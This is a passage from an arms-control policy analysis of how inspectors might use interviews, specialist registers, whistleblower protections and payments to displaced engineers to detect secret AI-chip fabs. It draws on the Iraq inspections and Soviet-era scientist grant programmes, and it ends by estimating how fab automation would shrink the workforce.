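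Scher and colleagues note that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors may also question a site's operators when they visit to look for undeclared nuclear material. They add that the agency's rules do not protect informants from their own governments.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) went much further. It let inspectors interview any Iraqi they chose, inside or outside Iraq and without an official present, and help interviewees and their families travel abroad. Iraq also had to name everyone who had ever worked in its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Any omission from its weapons declaration would count as a further breach. But the Council imposed these terms on a country that had lost one war and was threatened with another.

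### Four hundred names

UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, asked Iraq for the names of its specialists in December 2002. Iraq's list left out some people it had named in an earlier declaration, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Iraq had named about 400 chemical and biological experts, while earlier UN reports had linked more than 3,500 people to those programmes. The inspectors could tell that the list was incomplete only because they had older lists to compare it with.

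Iraq was much more willing to show inspectors its buildings than to let them meet its scientists alone. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, nearly always with prompt access. It had also asked 28 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all of them refused at first.

In January, Iraq promised to encourage people to accept private interviews. UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reported that Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, complained that this had changed nothing. People would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official beside them. One man came to a hotel with an official and insisted that the official stay as a witness, so the interview did not take place (IAEA (2003)). Nuclear inspectors flew to a site in the north to interview another man, who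 also declined to speak in private. They interviewed him with someone from the directorate in the room.

Three people who had refused changed their minds just before Blix returned to Baghdad for talks on 8 February. The timing suggests the government had been deciding who would talk. Blix called their interviews informative. More interviews followed, including about four hours with a senior scientist and two and a half hours with a missile expert, both without an Iraqi witness (UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*).

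Blix said in a speech carried by CNN (2003) that by March, Iraq seemed to be encouraging people not to ask for an official to be present or for the interview to be taped. A tape could let the government check what a scientist had said even if no official had been in the room. At the end of February, UNMOVIC was still working out how to hold interviews abroad, and the invasion began three weeks later.

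UNMOVIC's report gives no reason for the refusals. Many people may have feared for their families, which would explain why the Security Council had provided for relatives to travel. But a scientist who left with a spouse and children might still have had parents or brothers in Iraq. Others may have wanted a witness who could confirm that they had revealed no secrets.

The names were useful even when the people would not talk. In February, Iraq listed those who had helped to destroy its banned weapons in 1991. Blix reasoned that if Iraq still knew who had taken part, it must also have records of how much they had destroyed (text at Al-Bab, a website on Arab affairs).

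### Honest denials and rehearsed ones

Scientists who said in front of an official that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons left were mostly telling the truth, but inspectors could not tell their denials from rehearsed ones. The refusals were just as misleading, because they looked like concealment even though Iraq had little left to hide. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none.

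Inspectors looking for a secret fab would have the same difficulty. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has one, and they question an engineer who would know. If the fab exists, the engineer has been coached and has a 95 per cent chance of denying it convincingly. If it doesn't exist, the engineer will certainly deny it. One denial would lower the inspectors' estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. Twenty denials would lower it to about 4 per cent if each engineer had a separate chance of slipping up, but engineers who had rehearsed together might all tell the same story.

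Asking "is there a secret fab?" is therefore almost useless. Inspectors would do better to ask about details that an honest engineer can easily remember and a coached one has to invent, such as who covers the night shift or where the last three people to leave the team went. They could put the same questions to a colleague in another room. Honest people misremember too, so a mismatch would justify looking further but wouldn't prove a breach.

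Better lie detection would help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* favours research into it but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, advises against developing lie-detection technology because governments could abuse it.

### What the AI proposals offer

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These three could start quickly because they need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a loyal, carefully chosen group. One specialist in hardware manufacturing told the researchers that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because several have to approve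 it. Interviews could therefore be quite effective at revealing an unauthorised product in a declared fab.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's home state may oversee the interviews. Scher and colleagues say governments could extend this monitoring to chip engineers at extra cost, or monitor chip companies more cheaply, since a small rogue group would struggle to build a fab. That is a good argument about small rogue groups, but a government could build a fab, and monitoring known companies might not reveal it.

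*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 measures, also covers chipmaking mainly through companies. The table shows how far the three proposals cover fab workers.

| Measure | AI researchers | Fab workers |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Yes | Selected staff at chipmakers, or as a costly extension |
| Tracking where people work | Yes | Only as a costly extension |
| Resident auditors | Yes | Not proposed; inspectors would monitor the fab's chips |
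| Signed statements from several employees that no breach is under way | Yes | Not proposed, but easy to copy |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, including contractors and suppliers |
| Asylum for whistleblowers and their families | Yes | Yes |

Fab workers would have protection if they came forward, but inspectors would have less opportunity to seek them out. The signed statements would add little, because a state capable of hiding a fab could find five people to sign false ones.

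### A register of fab specialists

None of these proposals sets out a staff list for fabs, but a simple one might require each state to register the process, equipment and yield engineers at its declared fabs, along with repair specialists. Technicians are too numerous and too easy to replace to list by name, so the state would report only their number. Each entry would give a person's specialism, workplace, start date and previous employer. When someone left, the state would add the next employer and keep the entry for five years. It could update the register every 90 days, the interval that Scher and colleagues suggest for registers of AI chips.

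Inspectors would choose interviewees at random from the list of declared specialists. The state and the inspectors would each hand over a sealed number, then open both and use the sum to pick the names, so that neither side could steer the choice. The state would have a day to produce each person.

Suppose a state lists 5,000 specialists on its register but leaves off 100 experienced engineers who work at a secret fab. Inspectors who draw names at random from the register will never pick those 100, so they would have to hear about them from someone else. Suppose 500 of the registered engineers once worked closely with a missing one, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning that colleague if interviewed. Fifty interviews would then give a 40 per cent chance of hearing about at least one missing engineer, and 200 would give 87 per cent. If coaching cut each person's chance of mentioning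 the colleague to 1 per cent, 200 interviews would give only an 18 per cent chance.

Five teams, each holding two interviews of two and a half hours a day, would take about a month to complete 200 interviews. The interviews would also produce false leads, because many people lose touch with former colleagues who have simply changed careers.

The state could instead register the 100 engineers at a declared fab where they no longer work. A draw of 150 names would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. The state would have to bring that engineer back within a day to answer questions about a job someone else was doing. Other people drawn from the same team might say they had not seen the engineer for a year. A careful state would probably leave the engineers off the register, because that would be less risky.

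Inspectors would therefore need names from elsewhere, as they had in Iraq. Toolmakers' training records, patents and old online profiles could provide some. The inspectors could then ask the state to show a person's entry or explain why there was none. The register would be more useful for tracing individuals than for working out how many were missing, because it would not solve the counting problems described earlier. A false entry could itself be a breach, and proving that an engineer does not work where the state says is much easier than proving that a secret fab exists.

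### How would a worker report a secret fab?

Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary secure messaging does not protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the state has tampered with. They propose that inspectors run a secure building near the workplace and that the state regularly send relevant employees there. Each employee would stay for the same length of time, so that managers could not tell who had reported something. Sending all employees would be impractical at a company as large as TSMC, so only the most relevant would go.

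Interviews would work well for the staff of a declared fab, but a state would never send the crew of a secret one to be interviewed. Those workers would need a channel they could reach on their own, such as an anonymous website or a foreign consulate. Workers who sleep on site and hand in their phones could use neither until they had time off.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their relatives, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and provides anonymous reporting channels. But it also requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese fab would therefore reach the Chinese government. The draft protects the engineer's identity, but details of a machine or a shift could still reveal it. Inspecting the site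 would require the agreement of the treaty's council, whose first members are the United States and China, so China could block it.

An American who reported an American fab would have the same problem. Under these rules, either engineer would do better to report to the other government. Negotiators could fix this by letting the technical body withhold reports from the accused state and by removing that state's veto over inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bars members from refusing a short-notice inspection that another member demands, although no member has ever demanded one.

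Governments have offered asylum to people with secret knowledge before. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that admits up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They note that refugee law may need changing to cover people who report AI violations. But asylum mainly helps people who can leave. Their draft also promises travel documents, but these would be little use to an engineer whom border guards had orders to stop.

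Money is easier to provide. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information brings in, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might have no fines to share, in which case members would have to set up a fund. A reward of $10 million would be roughly 700 times what a Chinese citizen can earn for a valuable tip about a spy.

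Large rewards would also attract false reports. Baker and colleagues would limit this by paying only for independently confirmed claims. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of the text of their draft because states may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. A signatory would find that objection harder to make if the same fund also rewarded reports about its rivals.

### Spies, rivals and assassins

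States would worry that inspectors were spies. Iraq claimed publicly that inspectors' questions served intelligence purposes. Blix denied it, though he said he might not defend every question they had asked. The fear is reasonable, since an intelligence officer would want a private conversation with a foreign engineer. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance what inspectors may ask, so that employees can tell their government if an inspector goes further. But a government that knows the questions can rehearse the answers. Agreeing on topics instead of exact wording would make this harder.

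Companies would worry about trade secrets, because engineers know a fab's yields and machine settings. Inspectors looking for a secret fab mostly need to ask about people, places and dates, so they could leave out questions about settings. They would find it harder to avoid commercial secrets when checking a declared fab's output. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject particular inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection. A fab treaty could use the same rule to exclude inspectors with ties to a competitor.

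Headhunters could use the register to find a country's yield engineers and offer them three times their salary. The register could also put the people on it in danger. Assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, 13 years after a UN sanctions list named him, although nothing suggests that his killers needed the list to find him.

States could reduce both risks by keeping the register at home and giving inspectors only a code computed from each entry, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could work out the name. If the state later altered an entry, the entry would no longer match its code. Inspectors would see an entry only if they drew it in a sample or asked about that person by name, so they could not check the whole list for gaps.

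This would not protect engineers from their own government, which would have a complete list of the people whose passports it might want to hold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression. A treaty could require states to let registered engineers travel, and inspectors could then ask about any unexplained refusal.

Even with these safeguards, major powers would be unlikely to accept the terms that the Security Council imposed on Iraq. The United States would probably not let Chinese inspectors question Intel's engineers in private, and would be even less likely to let them fly the engineers abroad for interviews. States are more likely to accept interviews with one of their officials in the room, but inspectors would then have to rely mainly on comparing what different people said.

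## Can paying displaced specialists keep them out of secret programmes?

A treaty that closed fabs would put experienced engineers out of work, and anyone running a secret fab would want to hire them. Western governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed, and they paid tens of thousands of former Soviet scientists to do civilian research. The payments may have made some of those scientists less willing to work for Iran or North Korea. Similar payments to chip engineers would do much less to stop a government from using its own engineers in a secret fab. None of the 28 measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would pay or employ displaced specialists, so the Soviet case is the main precedent.

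### Twenty-two dollars a day

Soviet weapons institutes had between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists when the country broke up in 1991, and many of them soon lost their jobs or much of their pay. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit by the US Congress's investigative office, describes how the grants worked.

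Scientists sent a proposal through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify their weapons expertise. The centre then passed it to the donors. American officials checked its scientific merit and looked for military uses. They turned down a rocket for launching several satellites at once, for example, because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. The centre paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts and gave their institute up to 10 per cent of the project's cost for overheads.

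Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. They could claim pay for at most 220 days a year, or about $4,800. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, 75 per cent worked 100 days or fewer and only 3 per cent worked 200 or more.

By early 2001 the Moscow centre and a similar one in Ukraine had paid about 21,000 senior scientists, between 28 and 70 per cent of the original number. The US State Department thought the share was about half.

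### From Moscow to Astana

The table shows the size of the main programmes. Its rows partly overlap because the US Energy Department paid some of its scientists through the two centres.

| Programme | Money | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| ISTC, since 1992 | Over $1.5 billion | Over 85,000 scientists |
| Ukrainian centre, since 1993 | Over $470 million | Nearly 2,400 projects |
| US Energy Department programme, 1994 to 2007 | About $309 million | Over 16,770 people |
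| Energy Department work in Iraq, to May 2007 | $2.7 million | 29 projects |
| Energy Department work in Libya, to May 2007 | $0.9 million | 5 projects |

Russia needed the money less as its economy recovered. In 2007 a senior Russian atomic official told American auditors that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant. A few years later Russia spent more than a year signalling that it would leave the ISTC. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* links the decision to Russian scientists' loss of political influence. Russia did leave, and the centre is now based in Astana, Kazakhstan, according to the ISTC.

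The centre now funds research that has little to do with unemployed weapons designers. In December 2025 its board approved Japanese funding for projects on wild cereals in radioactive soil and on producing hydrogen using sunlight or farm waste (ISTC).

The Ukrainian centre approved $16.2 million of funding for 2025 and has been helping scientists displaced by Russia's invasion. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration ordered the United States to withdraw from it and 65 other organisations. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports that the withdrawal leaves the European Union, previously one of two major donors, as its only major donor.

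The programmes for Iraq and Libya were much smaller. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the Energy Department's Iraqi projects, on subjects such as radon and salt-tolerant wheat, were short-term because of the fighting, and that most had no commercial future. The department's own laboratories spent 97 per cent of the Libyan programme's money on management and oversight. Only about $24,000 reached Libya, which had an estimated 200 weapons scientists. The Libyan government was still paying those scientists, so the Americans concentrated on converting their workplaces, including a nuclear research centre that switched to desalination.

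### Who would work for Iran or North Korea?

The best evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth would consider working in a rogue state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12 per cent of scientists who had received a Western grant would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not.

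Ball concluded that "the programs work". The difference is large, but the grants may not have caused it, because scientists chose whether to apply and donors chose whom to pay. Suppose 10 per cent of scientists with Western contacts would consider such a move, and 30 per cent of those without. If 90 per cent of grant holders had Western contacts but only 25 per cent of the others did, the survey would find 12 and 25 per cent even if the grants had changed nobody's mind.

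Scientists who applied for a grant and were turned down would be a fairer comparison group. They made up 12 per cent of the sample, or about 72 people, but the summary combines them with those who never applied. Even if they were reported separately, a group that small would give a figure accurate only to within about 10 percentage points. A future programme could produce better evidence by paying every applicant who scored above a fixed cutoff, so that researchers could compare applicants just above it with those just below.

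The sample also left out the institutes that did Russia's nuclear weapons work, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to them. But the surveyed scientists who had done weapons research were no more willing to leave than the rest, so leaving those institutes out may not have changed the result much. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey, and grant holders had a reason to give reassuring answers.

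Considering a job also does not mean taking it. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Most people who lost weapons work evidently found legal work, with or without a grant. A few did look for buyers. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the germ-weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow (Issues in Science and Technology).

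### Did the grants support weapons institutes?

The 2007 audit found that much of the Energy Department's money had gone to people it was not meant for. Auditors examined payments to 6,453 participants in 97 projects. Of these participants, 54 per cent had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they had received 40 per cent of the money. Fifteen per cent of all participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were too young to have done much for the Soviet programmes. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors interviewed said the grants helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

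The department also overstated how many permanent jobs it had created. It reported 2,790, nearly a third of them part-time. One institute had reported 350 jobs but could confirm no more than 160. Another project, on thorium nuclear fuel, was reported to have created 510 jobs, but a separate government contract had paid for more than 400 of them. By the time of the audit, no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

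The programmes originally aimed to move older scientists into permanent civilian jobs, the political scientist Sharon Weiner writes in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*. This was difficult, so they drifted towards giving scientists short research contracts, which was much easier, and telling Congress how many thousands had taken part. Younger scientists suited these contracts, but many of them expected to stay in weapons institutes. Some attempts to create jobs also offended the scientists they were meant to help, one of whom compared the low-tech work on offer to asking the bomb designers at Los Alamos to make nappies.

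Critics argued that the grants had subsidised the Russian arms industry. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, said that whatever good the Moscow centre had done, it "probably undid by supporting these institutes" (Lincoln Daily News (2011)). The centre did not pay for weapons research, but its rules let scientists return to their institute's other work, including nuclear weapons work, when they were not on a project. A grant that kept an expert at an institute could therefore help both its civilian and military research.

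Weiner thinks some critics went too far, particularly those who cited some institutes' work on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr to claim that the United States was funding an Iranian bomb. Sokolski's argument is more convincing for the 2000s than for the early 1990s, when many of these scientists could barely support their families.

### How many chip workers would need new jobs?

The number of specialists displaced depends on what a treaty prohibits. If it allowed AI chips and only tracked them, nobody would need to lose a job. If it banned new AI chips but left the fabs open, most of the staff could make processors for phones and ordinary servers instead. The job losses would fall mainly on people who package AI processors or make high-bandwidth memory.

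A cap on production would displace fewer people than the size of the cut suggests. As estimated earlier, cutting a small fab's output by 90 per cent would reduce its staff by little more than a quarter.

Closing every leading-edge fab would put about 50,000 people out of work, assuming about 20 plants with 2,500 people in each. If half of them were engineers and other professionals, as at TSMC, a secret fab that needed 102 engineers would have to recruit only 0.4 per cent of those 25,000. A programme that found good jobs for 99 per cent of the professionals would still leave 250 looking for work.

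Many displaced specialists could move to older chip plants, display factories, software companies and other employers that already use people with chipmaking skills. Specialists in EUV lithography or the newest transistors would have fewer options. The operators of a secret fab would particularly want to recruit these people, so a payment programme with limited money should start with them.

Employing displaced specialists through research grants could repeat the problem Sokolski described. An engineer whose grant pays for work on better phone chips keeps the skills needed to make AI chips. A job in a solar factory would let those skills go out of date, though the engineer would probably enjoy it less and be easier to tempt away.

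### Competing with a recruiter

Soviet scientists were poor, so a grant of $22 a day, more than five times the average Russian wage, made a big difference to them. Chip engineers have savings and, at present, plenty of other job offers. At the Taiwanese pay levels described earlier, an equally generous offer to an average chip engineer in 2020 would have been about $300,000 a year.

Today's demand for these engineers might not survive a treaty, because the fabs that compete for them would close. In the first year, thousands of people with similar skills could apply for the same jobs. Payments would probably be most useful then, to support people until they find other work.

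Replacing the wages of all 50,000 people at an assumed $100,000 each would cost $5 billion a year, more than three times what the ISTC has raised in over three decades. Paying only the 2,000 scarcest experts would cost $200 million a year, which a group of rich countries could afford. But a recruiter would still have an advantage, because it could offer 102 engineers an extra $100,000 each for about $10 million a year. The programme would not know which engineers the recruiter wanted, so it would have to spend another $200 million a year to match the offer for all 2,000 experts.

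Payments could still make recruitment riskier for a secret programme. If they halved the share of engineers willing to join, roughly the difference in the Russian survey, one in six would accept instead of the one in three assumed earlier. For a fab that needed 100 experienced engineers, the number who refused but knew about the hiring would rise from 200 to 500.

Engineers can also pass on their skills without changing jobs. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that foreign students were increasingly learning weapons-related skills at institutes in the former Soviet Union, so knowledge could spread even if no scientist emigrated. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. A chip engineer on a generous grant could still teach a secret fab's recruits in the evenings.

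### Noticing who has gone

A grant programme also gives outsiders a reason to stay in touch with specialists. According to GAO, staff at the science centres spoke to project scientists about once a week and visited each project at least once for confidential interviews. Western partners also met the scientists at conferences. Centre staff compared timesheets with financial reports. In Ukraine, they caught one man claiming pay for days he had spent in hospital. An engineer who had moved to a secret fab would find it hard to keep up this much contact.

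The checks covered only the hours the centres paid for, and institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, long enough to bring someone back. If 102 engineers each did 50 days of grant work and spent the other 170 working days of the year at a secret fab, they would supply as much labour there as 79 full-time engineers. Full-time posts would close most of this gap, and unannounced video calls would make it harder to recall an engineer in time.

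More contact can also create suspicion. Weiner describes how several American programmes separately asked to visit the same Russian nuclear sites. The programmes created few jobs, which strengthened Russian security officials' view that the visitors had come to spy. A fab programme could reduce this suspicion by using one multinational office and by finding people work.

### When the recruiter is their own government

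The science centres were designed to stop scientists from selling their skills to other countries, and they depended on the home government's help. Russia decided which proposals the donors saw. Four germ-weapons institutes under its defence ministry never submitted any, so the State Department could not reach their senior scientists through the programme. The department also had to rely on Russia's word about who was a weapons expert. Russia was allowed to have nuclear weapons, so a physicist who returned to bomb work after a civilian project was not breaking a treaty, whereas an engineer who divided the week between a solar laboratory and a secret fab would be helping to break one.

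A government that closed two fabs under a treaty might have 2,500 displaced professionals. It could enrol 2,400 of them in a foreign-funded programme, send the other 100 to a secret fab, and claim that those 100 had retired or gone into software. The foreign money would help the government by supporting the people it did not need. The payments alone would not reveal the missing 100, but inspectors with an independent list of names could ask to meet them.

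Higher pay would not keep specialists out of their own government's secret programme, because the government can match the salary and add threats, travel bans and appeals to patriotism. Payments would work better against a country with no chip industry of its own, which would have to persuade foreign engineers to come. Those engineers could refuse without defying their own government, and a decent job at home would make refusing easier.

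A treaty could go further and offer displaced engineers jobs and residence in other member states, where their own governments could not easily recruit them. A government planning a secret fab would want to keep its best yield engineers at home, but so would an honest government that hoped to reopen its fabs when the treaty ended. A refusal to let them leave would therefore be only weak evidence of cheating.

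## Will automation make the workforce small enough to hide?

If machines could do fab workers' jobs, a state would have fewer people to recruit, pay and silence. AI software like that already in use or under test might cut the minimum crew, estimated earlier at about 340, to about 270. Adding capable robots might cut it to about 130. But the builders greatly outnumber the crew, and an automated fab would still need them.

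Automation can reduce the number of operators, the number of engineers for each process, and the need for rare tacit knowledge. Reducing the need for tacit knowledge would help a secret fab most, because the fab would no longer have to recruit veterans abroad. So far, though, there is less evidence for this change than for the other two.

### Fewer operators

A modern fab moves wafers automatically and uses scheduling software to decide which batch goes first. Control software measures finished wafers and adjusts the settings for the next batch. Image-recognition software sorts photographs of defects by type. People still maintain the machines, supply parts and look after the building, according to the Korean newspaper ET News (2026). They also install new machines, diagnose unfamiliar faults and change the process.

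Preventive maintenance (inspecting, replacing and recalibrating parts before they fail) is still largely manual. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association, found that more than 97 per cent of the logistics for machine components is unsuitable for robots (Shim, *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*). It also found that the industry takes more than eight years on average to implement the standards it agrees it needs. SEMI blames the delay on incompatible machines, data and packaging, not a lack of technology.

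Samsung wants fully unmanned fabs by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* (Saleem) links the plan to a costly dispute over bonuses. The 2030 target looks optimistic. ET News reports that Samsung will test robots in 2027 and start putting them into fabs in 2028, which leaves about two years to replace all the workers. The robots will probably start with preventive maintenance (Wang 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). In November 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and the American memory maker Micron were reportedly still working on a common way to charge fab robots (Chen 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

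Software is already saving some labour. *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) describes how Intel used AI agents for eight months on the systems that supply its fabs with very pure water, cooling, gases and chemicals, but not on the machines that process wafers. When a reading looks wrong, the agents collect the data, find similar past cases and draft a work order for an engineer to approve. They detected problems 30 per cent faster, cut technicians' workload by 15 to 20 per cent and saved more than 120,000 hours of labour a year, equal to about 55 full-time technicians on TSMC's Arizona shifts.

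Company-wide figures are a poor guide to whether fabs need fewer people per wafer than they used to. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that shipments rose from 12.9 million wafers in 2024 to 15.0 million in 2025. But TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million. If the same staff had filled the idle capacity, the number of people per 1,000 wafers a month would have fallen from 72 to 64 without any new automation.

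### Fewer engineers per process

Engineers find the settings for a new step largely by trial and error, and each trial uses up a wafer and hours of machine time. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated contest at the toolmaker Lam Research, in which engineers and algorithms each tried to etch a deep, narrow hole. Each trial cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of trials cost another $1,000. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, and the algorithms did it for less in only 13 of 300 attempts. When that engineer did the early work and the best algorithm took over, the median cost fell to $52,000.

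Those algorithms were given no prior information about etching. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that needed five rounds of trials, compared with 84 for a senior engineer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the engineer's comes from the Lam contest and the new method ran in a different simulation. The software had also been trained on a model of the machine, which a new fab could build only after collecting data.

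Language models can supply some of the knowledge that the Lam algorithms lacked. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a model process manuals and had it revise the rules that adjust a lithography mask so that its pattern prints correctly. After each trial, the model wrote notes on what had worked and consulted them before the next. Over ten trials per layout, it reduced the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on the layer that forms the transistors' gates, and from 22.1 to 15.7 nanometres on a wiring layer. When it could not update its notes, the gate-layer error fell only to 8.1 nanometres.

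Li and colleagues used simulations of an academic 45-nanometre process and did not compare the system with human engineers. But the model ran on four H100s, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, so a treaty like that would not stop a secret fab from using such a tool.

### Could a fab do without veterans?

All these tests covered a narrow task with a known target, whereas veterans are most valuable for tracing unexplained failures. *SemiFA* (2026) is an early attempt to help automate this diagnosis using the machines' alarms and settings. Language models can also draft a whole sequence of manufacturing steps, but *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) warns that they include steps the available machines can't perform. It recommends pairing the models with software that rejects impossible steps. That software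 would help a beginner avoid obvious mistakes, but it would not explain why a feasible process had a yield of 5 per cent.

AI is improving quickly, so this limit may not last. If software let a fab manage with 10 veterans instead of 100, the number of people who knew about the hiring because they had turned down a job would fall from the 200 estimated earlier to about 20. Many more countries could also find 10 veterans at home.

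A country with no chip industry would gain most from such software but would have the least data to train it on. A country with declared fabs could copy years of records to a hidden one. Its best yield engineers could then stay in their declared jobs, where inspectors would find them, while the hidden fab used software trained on their work. That would make tracking named experts, the most promising form of workforce accounting, much less useful.

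### Who would be left?

The table applies two levels of automation to the minimum crew. In the "software only" column, the cut in technicians uses Intel's figure of up to 20 per cent, and the other cuts are guesses. The last column is a guess about a kind of fab that nobody has built.

| Group | Minimum crew | Software only | Software and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and process technicians | 108 | 86 (−20%) | 27 (−75%) |
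| Control room | 18 | 9 (−50%) | 5 (−75%) |
| Facilities technicians | 23 | 18 (−20%) | 9 (−60%) |
| Guards and safety staff | 18 | 18 | 9 (−50%) |
| Process engineers | 48 | 36 (−25%) | 12 (−75%) |
| Equipment engineers | 24 | 18 (−25%) | 12 (−50%) |
| Yield engineers, and engineers who fit the steps together | 30 | 24 (−20%) | 12 (−60%) |
| Measurement, defect analysis and chip testing | 15 | 9 (−40%) | 3 (−80%) |
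| Repair specialists | 20 | 20 | 15 (−25%) |
| Managers, planners, buyers and computer staff | 35 | 28 (−20%) | 14 (−60%) |
| Robot technicians | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **339** | **266 (−22%)** | **128 (−62%)** |

With 12 process engineers, each of the fab's 12 areas would have only one. If one of them fell ill or left, the fab might have to stop until the software or a replacement could do the work.

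A secret fab would probably automate later than commercial ones. It might rely on older machines and used parts designed for people to handle, and it could not ask robot makers to visit and adapt their products. A general-purpose robot that could use ordinary tools would remove much of this disadvantage.

### Builders and suppliers

Automating a fab's operation does not reduce the number of people who build it. About 5,340 people would have seen the site of a small fab, counting the roughly 5,000 builders estimated earlier and a crew of 339. Cutting the crew to 128 lowers that total by only 4 per cent.

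Automation can also involve more outsiders. Samsung is choosing robot companies to work with, and the Taiwanese news site TechNews (2026) reports that Samsung shares live process data with its equipment and component suppliers as a step towards unmanned fabs. Intel's agents run on another company's software platform. A secret fab would have to develop such systems itself or hide from its suppliers where the systems were going.

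Automation could also help a secret project by causing layoffs at commercial fabs. If those fabs replaced half their engineers with software, thousands of experienced people would be looking for work, and recruiters could approach them without luring them away from good jobs.

### Fewer witnesses, or better ones?

One forecast is that human sources will become much less useful because fewer people will know about a secret fab. In the minimum crew, 137 engineers, testers and repair specialists would probably recognise that the fab made large, advanced processors. The most automated version has 54 such people. If each person were equally likely to expose the fab in both cases, the risk of exposure under the leak model described earlier would be about 60 per cent lower. The state could also vet, pay and watch 54 people more closely than 137.

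Automation may instead leave the remaining workers knowing more. An engineer who runs a whole area alone sees more than one who shares it with three colleagues. Software also undermines compartmentalisation by putting information in one place. Intel's software agents bring together data that engineers used to gather from several systems, and the model in *VPEvolve* writes notes on what it learns about the process. An engineer at a secret fab who copied such notes could leave with written evidence of much of what the whole team knew.

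The two effects would cancel out if each of the 54 people became about 2.5 times as likely to expose the fab. In the earlier example, one report in four reached someone who believed it and could act. If workers spoke up as often as before, that share would have to rise to about 63 per cent. Better documents could plausibly raise it that far for a few engineers, but probably not for the whole group. The number of useful reports from inside the fab would therefore probably fall, although each might reveal more. Reports that the site exists would fall much less, because most of them could come from builders.

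### A comparison with nuclear weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a similar contest between hiding and detection. In the model, states' ability to hide a nuclear weapons programme starts at a score of 20, and the world's ability to detect one starts at 50. AI and other tools raise the hiding score quickly at first, then more slowly towards a limit of 120. The detection score rises by 5 points in year three and by 4 in year seven. The model assumes that states attempt a secret programme once every 20 years on average and that the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent.

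The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. The last column assumes upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, with better sensors.

| Initial doubling time of the hiding score | Normal upgrades | Large early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

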